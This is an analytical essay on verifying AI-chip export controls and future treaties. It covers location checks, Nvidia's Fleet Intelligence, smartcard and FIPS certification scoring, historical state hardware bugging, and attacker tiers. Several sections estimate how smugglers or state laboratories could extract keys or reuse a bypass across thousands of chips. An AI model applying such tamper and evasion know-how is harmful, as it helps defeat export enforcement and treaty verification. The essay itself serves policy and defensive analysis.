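A single body would also be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, a chip's third owner might never learn that anyone had to report on the chip. But a central record would give corrupt insiders a single target.

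CSET concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic. It estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors and an independent operator, which may explain part of the difference. Even many times the IAPS estimate would be small compared with the $510 million of servers that one network allegedly diverted within a few weeks.

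The study also warns of "significant shortcomings" that limit the net value of location verification and have received too little attention. Some limits come from the method itself. For example, Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out the chip being in China, but a chip might take longer than that just to produce its signature.

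A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and every ping will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department has a separate rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress negotiated, Nvidia began to require its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It presented this data-centre monitoring software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. In early November, Nvidia made the software a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States.

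The software runs on the customer's servers and reports temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. It can also perform attestation. According to an Nvidia technical post, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, and the customer sees a pass or fail, daily or on demand.

Passing attestation is evidence that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product running approved firmware. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the Gatekeeper case, supports only monitoring.

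Attestation does not show where the chip is, but the software can estimate its location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, compares the accuracy to that of guessing a computer's location from its internet address. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish location in government audits or given a start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

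The owner can almost certainly switch the software off. Nvidia announced it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that cannot change how its chips operate, and said the chips have no hardware tracking or kill switches. Someone who controls a server can normally remove a program from it, and the chips should keep working.

The new requirement gives customers a commercial reason to leave the software running, because Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company whose machines disappeared from the system. Losing future orders would deter a real cloud business but not a smuggler who wants one large shipment. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

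Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement. Nvidia has said that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, so this was at most about 1% of them. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it runs the servers that evaluate the results and profits from the sales that a bad result might stop. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid such conflicts.

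### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. He recalls its representatives responding to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

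Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's announcement on 30 November, about two weeks after the interview, makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s. An occasional check of which country a chip is in would satisfy the bill, but some critics had a more ambitious system in mind. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale.

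The complaint that the system is "untested" is stronger. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the timing works, but not how the system performs against people who gain millions of dollars by defeating it. No public trial seems to have tested this.

Another objection is that a tracking mechanism could give attackers a new way into the chips. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Replying for the bill's supporters, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This goes further than the June text, which says only that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. A check that reads a signature is much less dangerous than a remote off switch, but any new software that communicates with an outside server needs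 protection from attack. The bill leaves a full analysis of new vulnerabilities to the assessment after two years, when the first mechanisms would already be in use.

### Why leads are enough for export enforcement

CSET expects location verification to help by "generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers". A lead only has to justify a closer look, so the system can make many mistakes and still be useful. In an invented example, a million exported chips are subject to checks, and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them. The checks flag half of the diverted chips, and network faults and neglected updates cause them to flag 1% of the rest.

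| | Chips | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Where they should be | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |

About one flag in three would point to a diverted chip, a rate investigators would welcome. Flags from a diverted shipment would tend to cluster around one customer, while those from network faults would be more scattered, and a phone call or a visit could clear up many of the false alarms. The 5,000 undetected chips would hamper an investigation only to a limited extent, because many of them would have passed through the same front companies as the flagged chips.

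Under a treaty, the same error rates could be unacceptable. Two in three flags would be false alarms, and to investigate flags, one government would have to repeatedly demand access to another's data centres. The inspected state could call this harassment or espionage. After thousands of false alarms, it could also dismiss a real violation as another malfunction.

Missed chips would also matter more under a treaty. If 5,000 chips out of a million went undetected, export controls would still keep most chips away from China. But a treaty might prohibit a single secret training run, and if 5,000 chips were enough for that run, a state could break the treaty completely while the other 99.5% of chips were either where they should be or flagged.

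A state would also make different errors from a smuggler. A detection rate of 50% might reflect smugglers' carelessness or lack of money. A government could practise on spare chips, concentrate on the few thousand it needed and wait until its method worked reliably. A 50% chance of exposure might deter a government that fears discovery, but only if it believed its own engineers faced the same odds.

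The Act could help a future treaty in a different way, by allowing Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that Congress should make this compulsory because the records could help verify a treaty. They would give inspectors a starting inventory for countries that import American chips, but would not cover chips that China makes for itself. They would also leave out chips inside the United States, which the Act exempts but which any treaty partner would want to count.

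## How certification laboratories rate an attacker

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale, but the bill includes no method. The payment industry already has one, because a thief can keep a stolen bank card indefinitely and the secret key in its chip is worth money. As part of certifying card chips, laboratories attack them and score how much effort each attack takes.

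The scoring method is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A manufacturer submits a product, a licensed laboratory tries to break it, and a certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate. Card makers, laboratories and European certification bodies adapted the method for smartcards in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, then adopted this adaptation for the EU's certification scheme in its *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The current edition is version 2, dated 16 December 2025 on ENISA's version-tracking web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*.

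### How an attack earns points

Laboratories give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample devices and equipment it needs. They score each factor twice, once for identification, which means working out the attack and showing that it succeeds, and once for exploitation, which means repeating it on another device of the same kind.

| Factor | Steps, from lowest to highest | Identification | Exploitation |
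|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour; under a day; under a week; under a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman; proficient; expert; experts in several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public; restricted; sensitive; critical; known to only a few individuals | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
| Samples | Under 10; under 30; under 100; over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
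| Equipment | None; standard; specialised; bespoke; several bespoke types | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

A proficient attacker can follow procedures written by others, while an expert can devise new ones or operate instruments that cannot be learned from a manual alone. The manufacturer shares restricted information with other firms under a non-disclosure agreement. Critical information stays with teams inside the company that have a strict need to know it. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more than that. Laboratories add points for attacks that depend on special test samples or on removing difficult packaging.

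The laboratory adds the two columns together, and the easiest successful attack determines the rating.

| Total points | The device resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

Makers of commercial products aim for the top of this scale. A draft European standard for smartcard platforms, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), covers only the Moderate and High levels.

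### Development cost and cost per chip

The identification column corresponds to the development cost in the cost formula, and the exploitation column corresponds to the cost per chip. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two. The Joint Interpretation Library explains that people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know both how hard an attack is to demonstrate and how hard it is to repeat once someone has published a script on the internet. Its method assumes that a different attacker uses such a script to carry out the exploitation. This is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

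But the method adds the columns, while the formula multiplies the cost per chip by the number of chips. Two attacks with the same total can therefore have very different costs when repeated on many chips, as in this invented example.

| | Reusable attack | Per-device attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Over a month, experts in several fields, sensitive documents, over 100 samples, bespoke equipment: 24 | Under a month, one expert, public information, under 10 samples, bespoke equipment: 13 |
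| Exploitation | Under a day, proficient technician, standard equipment: 7 | Over a month, one expert, bespoke equipment: 18 |
| Total | 31 (High) | 31 (High) |

On 10,000 chips, the first attack would take a technician at most 10,000 days of work, while the second would take an expert more than 800 years. A smuggler might pay for the first but never for the second, yet a chip would get the same rating whichever was its easiest attack. Commerce would learn more from the two subtotals than from the total.

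The gap is widest when every device shares one master key. Anyone who extracts that key from one device doesn't need to attack the others, so exploitation usually scores zero points.

ENISA also gives an example of how the surrounding system affects security. An attack that takes a week is useless if each card has its own key and the bank cancels that key within days of a reported loss, but even a year-long attack could succeed if the card holds a key that works across the whole system. Banks depend on cardholders to report a loss. Nobody who has bought a smuggled accelerator will report it, so the exporting side has to detect the smuggling on its own.

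### Rating a smuggling network and a state laboratory

The same table can give a rough idea of how difficult an attack a given adversary could manage. In the two examples below, the attacker wants to copy secret keys from accelerators so that forged answers pass a location check or an inspection. The assumptions are illustrative, and no laboratory has made these ratings.

| Factor | Smuggling network that hires a specialist | Points | State laboratory | Points |
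|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One to four months to develop, then under a day per chip | 5 + 3 | Over four months to develop, then under a week per chip | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | One expert, then a proficient repair technician | 5 + 2 | Experts in several fields, then one expert | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge | A leaked document that was under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 + 0 | Critical design files that an intelligence service stole | 6 + 0 |
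| Samples | Up to 29 spoiled chips | 1 + 0 | Over 100 spoiled chips | 3 + 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 + 4 | Several bespoke types, then one | 7 + 6 |
| Total | | 16 + 9 = 25 | | 29 + 14 = 43 |

In the smuggling example, the attacker has only a restricted document because the insiders in the cases so far allegedly worked in management and sales, and nobody has accused a chip designer. In both examples, the script contains everything the attacker needs to know for later chips, so knowledge adds no points under exploitation.

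Even a small network could afford this attack. At about $35,000 each, 29 spoiled chips would cost roughly $1 million. If the specialist and the equipment cost another $500,000 (a guess), the attack would cost about $2,500 for each of the 590 or so chips that the Taiwanese group allegedly got into China. The technician's time would add to that, but by the earlier estimate, a smuggler could spend $7,000 per chip on a bypass. A chip that barely earned the Moderate rating would therefore not be safe from this network.

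A High rating would be only slightly safer. If the network hired a laboratory with bespoke equipment for both phases, and had the expert rather than a technician treat each chip, the total would rise by six points to 31, enough to break a chip that only just earned the High rating. The attack would cost much more per chip, and would be profitable only if the better equipment and extra expert time added less than about $4,500 per chip.

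### Where the scale stops distinguishing attackers

The state laboratory's attack scores 43. With more time and equipment for each chip, and the most closely held design secrets, the total would rise to 54. But every total from 31 upwards gets the same rating, so a High certificate does not show whether the easiest known attack scores 31 or 54. Smartcard makers have little use for finer ratings in this range, since few thieves would spend so much on a card, but a treaty inspector would need them because government attacks fall within it.

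The scores for most factors also stop rising before they reach a government's resources. Four years of work scores no higher than five months, and a €5 million microscope scores the same as a €250,000 one. ENISA also sets a ceiling on samples. An attack that needs more counts as "not practical", and the device automatically rates High. For a product with a million units, the ceiling is 2,000 samples in identification and 500 in exploitation. At $35,000 per chip, 2,000 accelerators would cost $70 million, which a government could afford if it thought its security was at stake.

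The laboratories have limited time. ENISA expects the tests on a new chip to take about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. The evaluator then estimates how long the remaining work would take. A state looking for an unknown weakness can keep dozens of people on the search for years.

The points for an attack can also fall while the chips are still in use. Once certification bodies decide that an attack is mature, they stop counting the time and expertise that went into developing it. Bank cards expire after a few years and banks replace them with better ones, but an inspected state may want to keep its accelerators longer.

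None of the factors measures the risk of getting caught. An attacker who ruins the packaging earns the same points as one who puts everything back, even though a covert cheater would need to leave no trace. The scale may therefore understate how well a chip would resist tampering in a data centre that inspectors visit.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

Banks use hardware security modules, which are small protected computers, to handle customers' PINs and other secrets. According to IBM (2023), the card industry's rules require these modules for handling PINs in most payment networks. Many modules are also certified under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification programme with a Canadian agency.

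The current edition, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels, because a module might sit in a guarded building, an office or a completely unprotected place. The chipmaker AMD's primer *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) describe the physical requirements.

| Level | Physical requirements |
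|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and an opaque covering that hides the internal parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, tamper response at removable covers and doors, and protection against probes through openings. The module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, or pass tests under those conditions |
| 4 | Tamper response across the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

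The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most against an attacker who has time alone with the device. At level 3, the sensors may cover only the device's doors, so an attacker who gets in through one of its walls might not trigger them.

### IBM's level 4 module

IBM's 4770, a plug-in card for its z16 mainframes, achieved level 4 under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2. A conductive mesh surrounds the electronics, and sensors monitor temperature and voltage. IBM (2023) divides alarms into two types in its security policy for the card.

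- In a hard tamper event, the card erases its secrets in less than a millisecond and never works again. The causes are a break in the mesh, a storage temperature below about −38°C or above about 90°C, a very high voltage, or a dead battery.
- In a soft tamper event, such as an operating temperature below about 0°C or above about 83°C, the card stops until conditions return to normal, but keeps its secrets.

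This division keeps some harmless faults from destroying the card. The battery remains a weakness because the card needs power to detect tampering even when the computer is off. IBM tells owners to replace a low battery as soon as possible. A bank can manage this for a few dozen cards, but a data centre with 100,000 protected accelerators would be replacing batteries constantly.

These cards can also attest that they are genuine and intact. IBM's (2021) policy for the earlier 4769 describes a key unique to each card for this purpose. On the 4770, a second key encrypts the attestation key, and a hard tamper event erases the second key. An opened card therefore has no usable key for signing an attestation.

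IBM says the card needs no external physical monitoring, so this kind of protection could also work on a smuggled accelerator. But IBM's card stops working without its secrets, while an accelerator could keep working without its protected key unless its designers made it depend on that key.

### What a certificate promises

A FIPS certificate shows that an accredited laboratory tested a module against a list of requirements, but it doesn't estimate what an attack would cost. NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard is for sensitive but unclassified information, and NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries, without mentioning foreign governments. The standard's main goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, a criterion that fits smugglers better than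 states.

The certificate also covers only a particular configuration. IBM's policy for the 4769 covers the lowest layers of firmware. Owners buy the card to run an operating system and applications on it, but running either takes it outside that validation and requires a separate one. The 4770's certificate does cover the operating system and one set of application software. But NIST's *Certificate #4558* applies only when the card is in its approved mode, and it lists "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable.

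Certificates also expire. The 4770's was due to expire on 21 September 2026. All FIPS 140-2 validations moved to a historical list that day, according to *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a guide from the security vendor Entrust. Buyers could then no longer treat the old certificates as current, although the cards had not become easier to break.

A Common Criteria rating is more informative about attackers, because the laboratory has tried to break the product and scored the effort required. The smartcard rating method is for small devices, so a closer precedent for a protected server may be the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers hardware security modules, smart meters and tachographs (the devices that record truck drivers' hours). A truck company may want to falsify its own tachograph records, just as an inspected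 state may want to falsify the reports from its own chips.

A chipmaker could store an accelerator's key in a small, separate chip with a High rating. The certificate would then be good evidence that the key was hard to copy, but it would not cover the accelerator. Without copying the key, an attacker could still look for a way to make the certified chip sign false statements about the accelerator's work.

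### What accelerators have today

Recent data-centre accelerators already have several protections. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware and stops the chip from starting with unapproved firmware. Each chip has its own key for attestation. Confidential computing isolates a customer's data and encrypts it as it moves between the main processor and the accelerator, so the cloud company running the machine cannot read it.

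All of these defend mainly against attacks through software or over a network. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found that they did not protect the GPU itself (the accelerator chip) from physical attack. Nvidia has since extended confidential computing to the connections between accelerators in its Blackwell generation, and to whole racks in Vera Rubin. This protects data on more of the wiring, but unlike a mesh, encryption does not detect someone opening a chip.

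In 2025, three academic projects, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, defeated protections on Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000. In some cases they extracted attestation keys, and TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia accelerators that relied on those processors. Equipment at that price counts as "standard" on the Common Criteria scale. If one expert took more than a month to develop such an attack, and a proficient technician could then repeat it in under a day, it would score 11 points for development and 7 for repetition. The total of 18 is only Basic. Once certification bodies judged the attack mature, its score would fall to 8, too low for any rating. Both scores are below the 25 points that the smuggling network in the earlier example could manage.

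Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these protections to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with the processor's own protections, reduce the risk. These replies may satisfy a cloud company that guards its own building, but not a treaty inspector, because the guards at the data centre would work for the inspected state.

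## What a state can do to hardware

Certification laboratories spend a few months attacking a product, and nobody has published a test of what a government could do to an accelerator over several years. But in a well-documented older case, the Soviet Union secretly altered hardware that the United States relied on. In 1984, American technicians found Soviet listening devices inside IBM electric typewriters.

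### The typewriters in Moscow

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that the bugs were in 13 typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first bugged typewriter was on its way to Moscow by October 1976, and the operation went unnoticed for about eight years.

Each device sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the typewriter and looked like one solid piece. It sensed the movements of the typing mechanism, converted them to a digital signal, and radioed the text to a listening post in short bursts. The Soviets also swapped six moving parts for specially made copies. NSA engineers counted five generations of the device, three powered by batteries and two by mains electricity. They estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour. This most likely happened while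 Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy.

In terms of the cost formula, the attack cost a lot to develop but little to repeat. Sixteen installations would have taken about eight hours. At that rate, one technician could have altered 10,000 machines in about two and a half working years.

American inspectors had come close to finding the devices. In 1978, they found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician examined typewriters that year, but he assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's power supply and x-rayed only the parts connected to it. Judging by Maneki's shipping dates, the bugs in three of the four affected machines then in Moscow ran on batteries. Radio sweeps also failed. Much of the sweep teams' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the devices' short bursts. The Soviets hid the signals among their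 television broadcasts and could switch the devices off remotely while a team was nearby.

The successful search began with a tip from an ally. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, reports that French intelligence found a Soviet bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983. NSA analysts who later studied the bug judged that its components had required a large, modern industrial base to make, and inferred that the Soviets must have made more.

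NSA then replaced most of the embassy's electronic equipment and shipped about 11 tons of material home to examine it more thoroughly than it could in Moscow. About 25 people compared x-rays of each item with those of a known standard, using more than 10,000 sheets of film. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and x-rayed the whole machine. He later called the discovery luck. Battery-powered versions of the bug didn't need that coil, so a Soviet improvement to the design had made the bug easier to find.

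An accelerator is far more complicated than a typewriter, and an x-ray that reveals a hidden circuit board would not reveal a small change within a chip. An inspected state also keeps its accelerators for years, whereas the Soviets had each typewriter only briefly. NSA could take every suspect typewriter home because the United States owned it. Treaty inspectors would need permission to remove another country's accelerators, and they would need an accelerator known to be unaltered for comparison.

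They would also need good records. The State Department routinely destroyed its embassy records every two years, so the FBI could not establish who had used the bugged typewriters, and the damage was hard to assess.

### RAND's five categories of operation

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers the theft of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and sorts attackers by the size of operation they can mount. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same "operational capacity" categories to the theft of research ideas.

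| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies, in standard operations |
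| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

A state that secretly broke an agreement on AI would probably belong in OC5, the category for the few operations that the most capable states care about most, because the violation could decide the country's security. An OC4 budget spread over 5,000 chips comes to $2,000 per chip. An OC5 budget comes to $200,000 per chip, nearly six times the roughly $35,000 that a restricted accelerator costs.

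A smuggling network is harder to classify. Its skills fit OC3, which includes insiders as well as hired professionals. But by the earlier break-even estimate, the small Taiwanese group could have spent $4 million on a bypass, and the Super Micro network $118 million, which is more than ten times an OC4 budget. Money and skill increase together in these categories, but a successful smuggler may have plenty of money and nobody who can open a chip. The smuggler would have to find specialists willing to do illegal work, which might be harder than paying them.

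The scale also assumes that most attackers have to break in. OC3's outside attackers, for example, start with no access to the target organisation. A smuggler's customer and an inspected state already have the chip, so they may achieve more than their category suggests.

RAND warns against judging a state's reach by the price of an attack, because states build up capabilities and reuse them. Another attack can cost far less than developing the method did. Public cases also understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. Some claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the defences RAND proposed against OC3 would be enough against everyone.

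### Laboratories, factories and spare chips

Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips fail. Their engineers can remove a chip's packaging, photograph the circuit layer by layer, measure signals inside it, and use a beam of ions to cut or join tiny wires. An attacker could use the same instruments to learn how a protection works or to alter the circuit that enforces it. A country with a chip industry already has such laboratories and people who use them daily, while a smuggler would have to hire both.

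A state that owns the chips can also practice attacking them. Engineers destroy many chips while learning an attack, but the state can ruin a hundred before it touches one that inspectors will see. An attack's unreliability therefore loses much of its protective value, because inspectors see only the successes.

A factory can also make substitute parts, as the Soviets did for the typewriters. A state might replace a sensor or a cover with a copy that looks right but behaves differently. Substitution would be less useful against attestation, because a copied security chip would still need the original's secret key.

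Smaller attackers would struggle to match any of this. Experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated compromising the hardware supply chain as much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against one, but also argue that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for weak technology.

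### Chips made at home

A state that can make its own accelerators may not need to defeat protected ones, because tamper resistance constrains only the chips that have it. Suppose a country makes 500,000 accelerators a year, each half as fast as an imported one (both figures are invented). If it left 2% of them off its declarations, it would gain 10,000 secret chips a year, equivalent to 5,000 imports, without tampering with any.

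Scher and Thiergart discuss how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. Assessments of China's chip industry vary widely. Ansari's April 2026 review cites one analyst who considers Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in areas such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest circuits. Another documents Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third thinks self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". The first two could both be right, because a good design can make up for some of the weakness of older equipment. For a treaty, the number of chips China can make may matter more than whether each one equals Nvidia's best, since a state can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

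Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. There are few enough factories to monitor. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, according to a source that Ansari cites. Data centres are harder to monitor because newer training methods can split one job across many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small sites.

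The countries that dominate chipmaking could require protections on every chip they sell, but their leverage may not last. CNAS expected development to take 18 months to four years, and Ansari allows another four years for on-chip mechanisms to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are one researcher's scenarios, but they leave little room for delay. Stricter export controls might not preserve the leverage for longer, because in one model that Ansari describes, excessively strict controls can speed up the growth of a rival's own industry.

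### Ansari's case for tamper evidence

Ansari makes the most direct argument for what hardware protection should aim at. It divides attackers into three tiers.

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting. They mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can, in principle, deal with them.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** in permissive countries can carry out some physical attacks, such as inferring a secret from a chip's power use. They can do this selectively, but not on an industrial scale.
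- **States** can edit circuits, probe the inside of a chip or reconstruct its whole design.

Smugglers and their customers would mostly fall into the first two tiers. Ansari wants circumvention to cost these attackers more than compliance. For states, Ansari thinks it is enough that an attack leaves evidence. Ansari reasons that invasive attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". The greater danger is that a state compromises the supply chain and puts a backdoor in an entire production run.

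Ansari gives no figures for the claim about scale, but we can test it using the previous section's hypothetical state laboratory, which needed a specially built instrument and up to a week of an expert's time per chip. At a full week each, 5,000 chips would take about 100 expert-years, so 100 experts with an instrument each could finish in about a year. If each instrument cost $2 million, which is a guess, all 100 would cost $200 million, a fifth of an OC5 budget. The experts would make up a tenth of the OC5 workforce.

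For 100,000 chips, the same team would need about 20 years. Finishing in two years would take 1,000 experts and $2 billion of instruments, which is beyond even OC5. Ansari's claim therefore looks right for a large data centre's worth of chips and doubtful for a few thousand, which might be enough for a secret training run. The test also favours the attacker, because it assumes that nearly every chip survives and works at full speed afterwards.

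The risk of exposure probably limits a covert cheater more than money does. If the 5,000 altered chips were among 100,000 chips, inspectors who picked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The state's method would then have to survive a close examination. This supports Ansari's conclusion even where the argument about cost is weak, provided that inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they examine one. They might not, since the technician in 1978 examined the right kind of machine and still missed the bugs.

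Supply-chain compromise is a more serious problem for the conclusion. Ansari considers it a greater danger from states than later tampering, and tamper evidence does little about it. Tamper evidence records only interference that happens after the protection is in place. If someone adds a backdoor during manufacture, every seal will be intact, and an x-ray or cross-section will match other chips from the same run because they all have the same flaw. The NSA found the typewriter bugs by comparing suspect machines with clean ones. Inspectors of a compromised production run would have no clean chips from that run, so they would need an independent record of what the chip should look like, or a way to watch the factory.

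### When one invasive study yields a reusable attack

Ansari also assumes that an attacker who opens a chip gains only that chip. A state might instead open a hundred chips to learn how the protection works, and find a weakness it can exploit in all the others without opening them.

In a hypothetical example, the study costs $50 million, and treating each chip after that costs $50. An attack that requires opening every package costs $20,000 per chip.

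| Chips | Reusable attack | Opening every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 million | $2 million |
| 5,000 | $50.3 million | $100 million |
| 100,000 | $55 million | $2 billion |

The reusable attack becomes cheaper than the other at about 2,500 chips, and an OC5 operation could easily afford to use it on 100,000, so Ansari's economic limit no longer applies. The attack also leaves no physical evidence in the data centre, where inspectors could check every seal and find nothing wrong. The only damaged chips are the hundred from the study, which the state can destroy or keep away from inspectors.

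Individual keys and firmware updates still help, but defenders can patch a flaw only after they learn of it, and a state that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Updates also cannot fix flaws in the chip's permanent circuits. Designers could publish the designs of their security circuits so that outsiders can find flaws before a hostile laboratory does, although this would also save that laboratory some work.

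The inspecting party would then need evidence that does not depend on the chip's own protection. It could, for example, check whether the declared work accounts for the chips' running time. Scher and Thiergart describe having a verifier re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If this worked as intended, a state that had broken the protection would still have to explain plausibly what its chips had been doing.

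The likelihood of a reusable attack depends on the design, and nobody can estimate it reliably in advance. It is reasonable to treat tamper evidence as good protection against attacks on individual chips, but to assume that a well-funded state will eventually find a flaw it can exploit without leaving a mark.

### When smugglers and states work together

If a state laboratory gave smugglers a reusable attack, the smugglers would pay only the cost of applying it to each chip. In the invented example, the Taiwanese group could not have afforded a $50 million study, but it could have used the attack on all of its roughly 590 chips for about $30,000.

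A government might still hesitate to share its best bypass methods. A single seized server with a working bypass could reveal the flaw to the manufacturer, and a state saving the method for a treaty violation would then lose it. It would have less to lose by sharing an older method or one that the next update would probably block. Investigators who find a bypass on smuggled hardware should tell the people who design treaty verification, because the same flaw may exist in chips that an agreement relies on.

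Smugglers can also help a state by buying for it, as an FBI official has alleged in Lui's case. A laboratory that wanted 100 chips to practise on would need only 13 servers, and the Taiwanese group allegedly got 74 into China. Export controls are unlikely to keep so few from a determined state, so the designers of a protected chip should assume that hostile laboratories will have copies to study.

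Smuggling could also give a state a hidden stock of AI chips before any treaty begins. The chips that have reached China so far predate any requirement for location verification, and traffickers have falsified the records of who bought many of them. If smugglers had brought in 50,000 chips and a tenth were in undeclared state facilities, the state would already have 5,000 that protection built into later models would not affect.

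## A tamper-proof enclosure for every chip

Protection on future accelerators could still cover most of the computing power that a later agreement would limit. The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would seal every accelerator in a shell with a small computer that checks the accelerator's work. If even a government's best laboratory could not break into the shell, inspectors would not need to visit the data centre.

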